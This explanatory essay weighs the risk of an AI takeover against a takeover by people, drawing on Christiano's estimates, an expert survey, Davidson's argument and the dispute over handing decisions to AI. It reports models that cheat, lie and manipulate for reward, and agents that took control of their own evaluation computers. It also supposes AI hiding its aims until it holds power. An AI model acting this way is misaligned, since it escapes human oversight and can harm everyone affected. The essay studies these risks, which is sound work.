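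Paul Christiano gave three public talks on the risk of an AI takeover, the Hinton Lectures, in November 2026. Christiano co-invented reinforcement learning from human feedback, a standard method of training chatbots, and led safety at the US government's main AI agency from 2024 to 2026. He sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation but spoke only for himself. He uses "takeover" to mean that AI systems run the world as people do now, and that anyone who tried to stop them would have as little chance as one person against the US military.

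In the transcript of his interview with Wiblin, Christiano puts the chance at roughly 50% if developers build AI as quickly and easily as they can. He hopes the real chance is much lower because they won't develop it in the very fastest way, but he thinks it is exceptionally high even with realistic policies. He warns that any number is subjective because there are no comparable past events to count.

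Christiano was more specific about the near future in an interview with Dwarkesh Patel, which Mowshowitz summarises on thezvi. He said the risk over the next year looks more like 10% than 1%, and significantly more than 10% if developers go at full speed. He put the chance of superintelligence within a year at about one in three if nobody slows down. These figures are roughly consistent, because a one-in-three chance followed by a 50% chance comes to about 17%.

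Christiano's argument starts with training. Developers reward models for high scores, and models increasingly cheat, lie and manipulate people to get them. When developers penalise cheating, models sometimes learn to cheat more cleverly. He thinks the agents that broke into Hugging Face followed almost the same path as an attempted takeover, since they gained control of the computers that ran their own evaluation. But they did not treat people as obstacles or aim to take over completely.

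This argument is weakest where it moves from controlling a company's computers to controlling a country. Mowshowitz, who shares much of Christiano's concern, lists several ways such an incident could end without a catastrophe. The AI might get its reward and lose interest in further control, or decide that going further was too risky. People might also notice in time to undo the damage.

Other writers think the danger lies mainly in how people use AI. Two of them, writing in Breakthrough Journal, say they have no special knowledge of AI but have spent much of their careers studying claims of environmental catastrophe. They call misalignment incoherent because people apply the term both to a model that follows an order to make a bioweapon and to one that hacks a website against its instructions. Classifying the first case as misuse and the second as a loss of control resolves this problem.

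Their argument about the evidence is better. They say every well-known incident involved models that developers were testing to their limits, and they see no clear evidence of dangerous misalignment in commercial models with reasonable safeguards. This is a good reason not to expect an ordinary chatbot to behave like the agents in July. But a company's strongest models are often unreleased, like the one those agents ran on.

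The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor predict in *AI as Normal Technology* (AI Snake Oil, 2025) that control will stay mainly with people and organisations, and that a growing share of human work will be controlling AI. They expect large economic and social effects to take decades, because organisations adopt new methods much more slowly than researchers invent them. That may be true of hospitals and courts, but AI companies can use their own models in research as soon as they are trained. Mowshowitz reports data from Anthropic and METR that are consistent with AI progress having roughly doubled in pace in the past 6 to 12 months.

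If "disaster" includes harms short of a takeover, people are clearly the more likely cause. Governments already use AI to suppress protest, and no AI has yet taken permanent control of anything. Whether people or AI are more likely to cause a takeover depends on how fast companies develop AI. Someone who accepts nonplus's 23% can conclude that people are the more likely danger only if they also believe developers will keep the chance of an AI takeover below about a fifth. After the events of July, that is hard to believe while companies are racing, but it would be more plausible if they slowed down.

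### Which takeover would be worse

Davidson, who also co-wrote the report on AI-enabled coups, tentatively concludes in *Human Takeover Might be Worse than AI Takeover* (2025) that an AI takeover would be less bad than a human one. He argues that evolution and everyday life often reward people for selfishness, while developers can watch an AI system far more closely during training and try to reward only good behaviour. He also found the chatbots of early 2025 kinder, more patient and more honest than most people.

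But the AIs and people who seize power are not typical of their groups. Suppose the values of every person and AI could be scored, with higher scores for better values. People average 0 with a standard deviation of 1. Future AI systems average 1, but with a standard deviation of 2 because their values are harder to predict. In each group, the 16% with the least restraint would seize power if they could. The table gives the average score of each group's 16% for different correlations between restraint and good values.

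| Correlation between restraint and good values | People who seize power | AI systems that seize power |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | −1.5 | −2.1 |
| 0.5 | −0.8 | −0.5 |
| 0 | 0 | 1 |

With a perfect correlation, AI has better values than people on average, but AI that seizes power has worse values than people who do, because AI's values vary more. Davidson doubts that the correlation is that strong for AI, because developers might fail to teach a system to respect laws and human control but succeed in teaching it to care about people. He suspects the link is stronger for people, since those willing to take over the world are probably unusually ruthless and self-obsessed. If the correlation is 1 for people and 0.5 for AI, people who seize power score −1.5 and AI that does so scores −0.5, so a takeover by people is worse.

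Davidson adds that people can be sadistic or vengeful, while an AI with strange goals would have no reason to want anyone to suffer. A ruler with AI might also make enormous mistakes that a smarter AI would avoid, unless he took its advice. But a ruler who was secure and extremely rich would have less reason to mistreat people.

Readers challenged this when discussing *Human Takeover Might Be Worse than AI Takeover* on the forum LessWrong. One pointed out that AI systems often learn goals their trainers never intended. For example, an image system meant to identify tumours learned to identify the rulers in the photographs. If a powerful AI's goals were that far from what its developers wanted, it might kill everyone as a side effect, whereas hardly any capable person wants humanity to die out.

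Another reader answered that no one has ever had enough power to do without other people. Even Hitler needed followers, but a ruler whose AI could replace them might kill almost everyone. The critic replied that most of what rulers want beyond physical comfort, such as love, admiration or fear, has to come from other people. Survivors could also still hope for a better government, which extinction would make impossible.

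The critic's point about extinction is the strongest reason to think an AI takeover would be worse. Some people would still prefer extinction to a ruler who used AI to torture them indefinitely, but such a ruler would have to be unusually cruel even for a dictator. Christiano thinks many people would probably die during an AI takeover or soon afterwards.

The argument that an AI would be kinder has also weakened since Davidson made it in January 2025. He warned that developers would increasingly train models on automated tasks that reward success rather than kindness, and that such models might create a future of little value to people. Christiano's evidence that models cheat to get high scores suggests that this training has had some of the effects Davidson feared. If alignment is difficult, an AI takeover is both more likely and more harmful, because the AI's values will probably be further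 from those its developers intended.

At Christiano's even odds of an AI takeover, a takeover by people would be the greater danger overall only if it were more than four times as bad. Davidson's tentative argument doesn't support a difference that large. If the chance of an AI takeover were 10%, a takeover by people would be the greater danger even if it were only half as bad.

### What experts think

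*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) is the largest recent survey comparing these dangers. It surveyed 272 experts in three rounds between September and November 2025, using the Delphi method, in which experts answer questions, see the group's answers and reasons, and then answer again. For each risk, the experts divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic. The catastrophic level included more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, and comparable damage to something like democracy or privacy.

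The table gives the average chance of a catastrophe from five of the 24 risks by 2030. "Business as usual" means no new measures against AI risks, and "mitigations" means practical, cost-effective ones.

| Risk | Business as usual | With mitigations |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous AI capabilities | 21.5% | 12% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21.0% | 12% |
| Power centralisation | 18.0% | 11% |
| AI pursuing goals that conflict with people's | about 17% | 9% |
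| Competition between developers or states | 16.6% | 7% |

The experts didn't rate loss of control as clearly more or less likely to cause a catastrophe than competition or power centralisation. The 95% confidence interval for power centralisation runs from 12.1% to 24.8%, so the small differences between these risks mean little. Power centralisation was among the top three concerns of 23.5% of the experts, second only to weapons and cyberattacks at 26.8%. Competition and power centralisation were both among the five worst risks by average severity, but AI with conflicting goals was not.

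The categories also overlap. Dangerous capabilities covers harm caused by criminals, misaligned AI and accidents, so it counts for both sides of the comparison. Power centralisation includes an unfair distribution of benefits as well as dictatorship. The study also puts a $100 billion loss and human extinction at the same level, so it can't show which kind of takeover would be worse.

Experts rated only the risks they said they knew about, which may have raised the estimates if people specialise in what worries them. Saeri and colleagues note that such experts often give higher chances of extreme outcomes than people with a good record of forecasting. The survey also ended before the Hugging Face break-in. The survey is good evidence that many specialists take both dangers seriously, but it can't measure how probable those dangers are.

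Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026, first posted in 2025) studied the arguments behind such opinions in *Why They Disagree*. They used language models to break down what guests on the Lex Fridman podcast said about AI into separate premises, then compared 9,182 pairs of optimistic and pessimistic arguments about existential risk. Of the underlying disagreements, 40% were about causes, 26% about forecasts, 19% about current facts and 11% about values.

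For example, the computer scientists Yann LeCun and Roman Yampolskiy both consider human extinction unacceptable. LeCun expects AI to improve gradually and thinks good AI systems could limit the damage from bad ones. Yampolskiy thinks humanity would get no second chance if it failed to control superintelligence. Better evidence about how quickly AI improves, or whether one AI system can contain another, could in principle bring their conclusions closer together.

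The podcast study can't show which of them is right. Its guests aren't a representative sample of experts, and they may have reasons they don't mention. The guests also weren't asked to compare a takeover by people with one by AI. That comparison probably depends more on values, because people can agree about what a dictator or an AI would do and still disagree about which outcome is worse.

### Whether to hand decisions to AI

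If selfish people are the main danger, it might seem better to let a kinder AI decide. The pseudonymous blogger Bentham's Bulldog (2026) argues in *We Should Hand Off To Morally Reflective AIs* that people should eventually hand most high-stakes decisions to AI systems that can reflect on and revise their values. The proposal applies only once these systems are aligned, coherent and well tested.

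A handover can involve trust, decisions or both, according to *Types of Handoff to AIs*. A bank that lets AI run all its security but has managers approve every loan has handed over a lot of trust but few decisions. A town that lets AI control its traffic lights unchecked has handed over decisions but much less trust. The proposal for morally reflective AI would hand over a lot of both.

An AI that seizes power has shown that it doesn't respect people's wishes. A voluntary handover avoids that problem, but an AI seeking power could behave well in every test until it had power. Someone also has to choose which AI to put in charge, and if a handful of executives do, they also choose the values everyone else will have to live by.

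The question became a public dispute in late November 2026, after Axios reported that many people inside Anthropic believed humanity should give up some decisions to superintelligent AI. Critics called the idea of putting AI in charge "handoverism". The Axios report relied on unnamed sources and a company slide, several years old, that described a better world as a "utopia ruled by god in a box", according to Ya Libnan's *Anthropic CEO rejects notion that humans should surrender free will to AI* (2026). An Anthropic spokesperson said the company trains Claude not to undermine human oversight, according to NDTV Profit's *Dario Amodei Calls 'Human Free Will' Claims About AI 'Absurd'*.

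Executives at rival companies publicly defended human control. Alexandr Wang of Meta rejected giving AI control of society, and Sam Altman had called for protecting human authority over the future. According to Yeni Şafak's *Tech leaders push back on Anthropic view of handing power to AI*, competitors also worried privately that talk of giving up control would increase political opposition to the industry. Their objection may be sincere, but it also serves their commercial interests.

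Amodei called it absurd to suggest that he favoured a handover. He argued that supporters of autocracy have claimed for thousands of years that it makes better or faster decisions than democracy. Even if they were right, he said, people should not give up legitimacy or self-determination for efficiency or security, and he applied the same argument to government by AI. He was more open to letting AI do whole tasks, such as driving a car or designing a drug, but wanted limits on AI that builds more powerful AI without human supervision. Ya Libnan reports that he also accused rivals of repeating slogans about human control without changing their products.

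Mowshowitz writes on thezvi that this matches Amodei's other public statements. The anonymous reports may accurately describe what some employees believe, but they are weak evidence of what Amodei intends.

Amodei's argument from legitimacy is also a reply to Davidson's hope for a kinder ruler, because people can object to a ruler they didn't choose and can't remove, however kind it is. The argument applies to AI companies too. The journalist Garrison Lovely objects in Obsolete's *Dario Amodei Has a Funny Conception of Democracy* that nobody voted on whether to build AI that could replace people. Amodei told CBS in September that he would consider joint oversight by several elected governments, which he said would take years to arrange. Until then, companies will keep making many of these decisions without a democratic mandate.

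### How each danger can lead to the other

Legitimacy gives people a reason to keep control but doesn't remove the competitive pressure to give it up. In OpenAI's *The Silent Consensus*, Dean Ball asks readers to imagine a company whose AI does research, negotiates contracts and invests money better than people can. If human managers only slow the company down, its owners have a strong reason to let AI take over, and their competitors then have to do the same. Kulveit and colleagues apply similar reasoning to governments and culture. In both accounts, people can hand over power without deciding that AI should rule.

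Comments from people in the industry offer some support for this. An OpenAI employee who posts as "roon" wrote that organisations that began with different goals end up helping to bring about advanced AI and giving more of themselves to it. The writer Ruxandra Teslo said that some people in Silicon Valley want an outside force to stop them because they feel unable to stop on their own. These are impressions, but they describe the pressure that the models of racing firms would predict.

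Mowshowitz thinks no AI company has a workable plan for keeping people in charge of superintelligence, and the only good option he sees is not to build it. Boaz Barak is more hopeful that people could use AI to monitor other AI and keep dangerous systems weaker than trustworthy ones, though he thinks this will fail on the present course. According to Mowshowitz, making it work would require a limit on the speed of progress, which Barak doesn't know how to set or enforce.

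Efforts to prevent a handover could concentrate power. In an October lecture, Ball suggested restricting information about AI to a trusted few and perhaps nationalising the industry, according to The Harvard Salient's *Dean Ball and the “Human Chauvinism” Trap of AI*. The magazine is critical of Ball and objects that this would create a monopoly run by government and a few companies. Narayanan and Kapoor warn that drastic measures against superintelligence would do great harm if AI turned out to be an ordinary technology.

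The formula for the two kinds of takeover can illustrate these effects. All the numbers in the table are invented, including the starting chances.

| Situation | f | g | Takeover by AI | Takeover by people | Either |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 30% | 10% | 30% | 7% | 37% |
| Better alignment | 20% | 10% | 20% | 8% | 28% |
| Control by a few projects | 20% | 25% | 20% | 20% | 40% |
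| Faster race | 40% | 15% | 40% | 9% | 49% |

Better alignment reduces the total risk but makes a takeover by people slightly more likely, because would-be rulers need AI that obeys them. Restricting AI to a few projects can make a takeover by AI less likely but still increase the total risk if it gives those projects too much power. A faster race makes both kinds of takeover more likely in this example, because developers have less time to make AI safe and governments have less time to protect themselves against a coup.

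A takeover by a person could make a later takeover by AI easier, which the formula misses by treating the two as alternatives. A ruler who replaced soldiers and officials with AI would also remove many of the people who could stop that AI if it later disobeyed him. He might keep using a system he distrusted because shutting it down would leave him defenceless against his rivals.

Fear of AI could in turn lead to rivalry between people, through theft. Christiano worries that if a company built a dangerously powerful model and delayed releasing it, someone might steal the model or the methods for building it. Mowshowitz adds that the company would then be in a close race with an opponent less able to use the model safely, and would find it much harder to keep waiting. Christiano therefore wants companies to improve their security before they build a model they may have to hold back.
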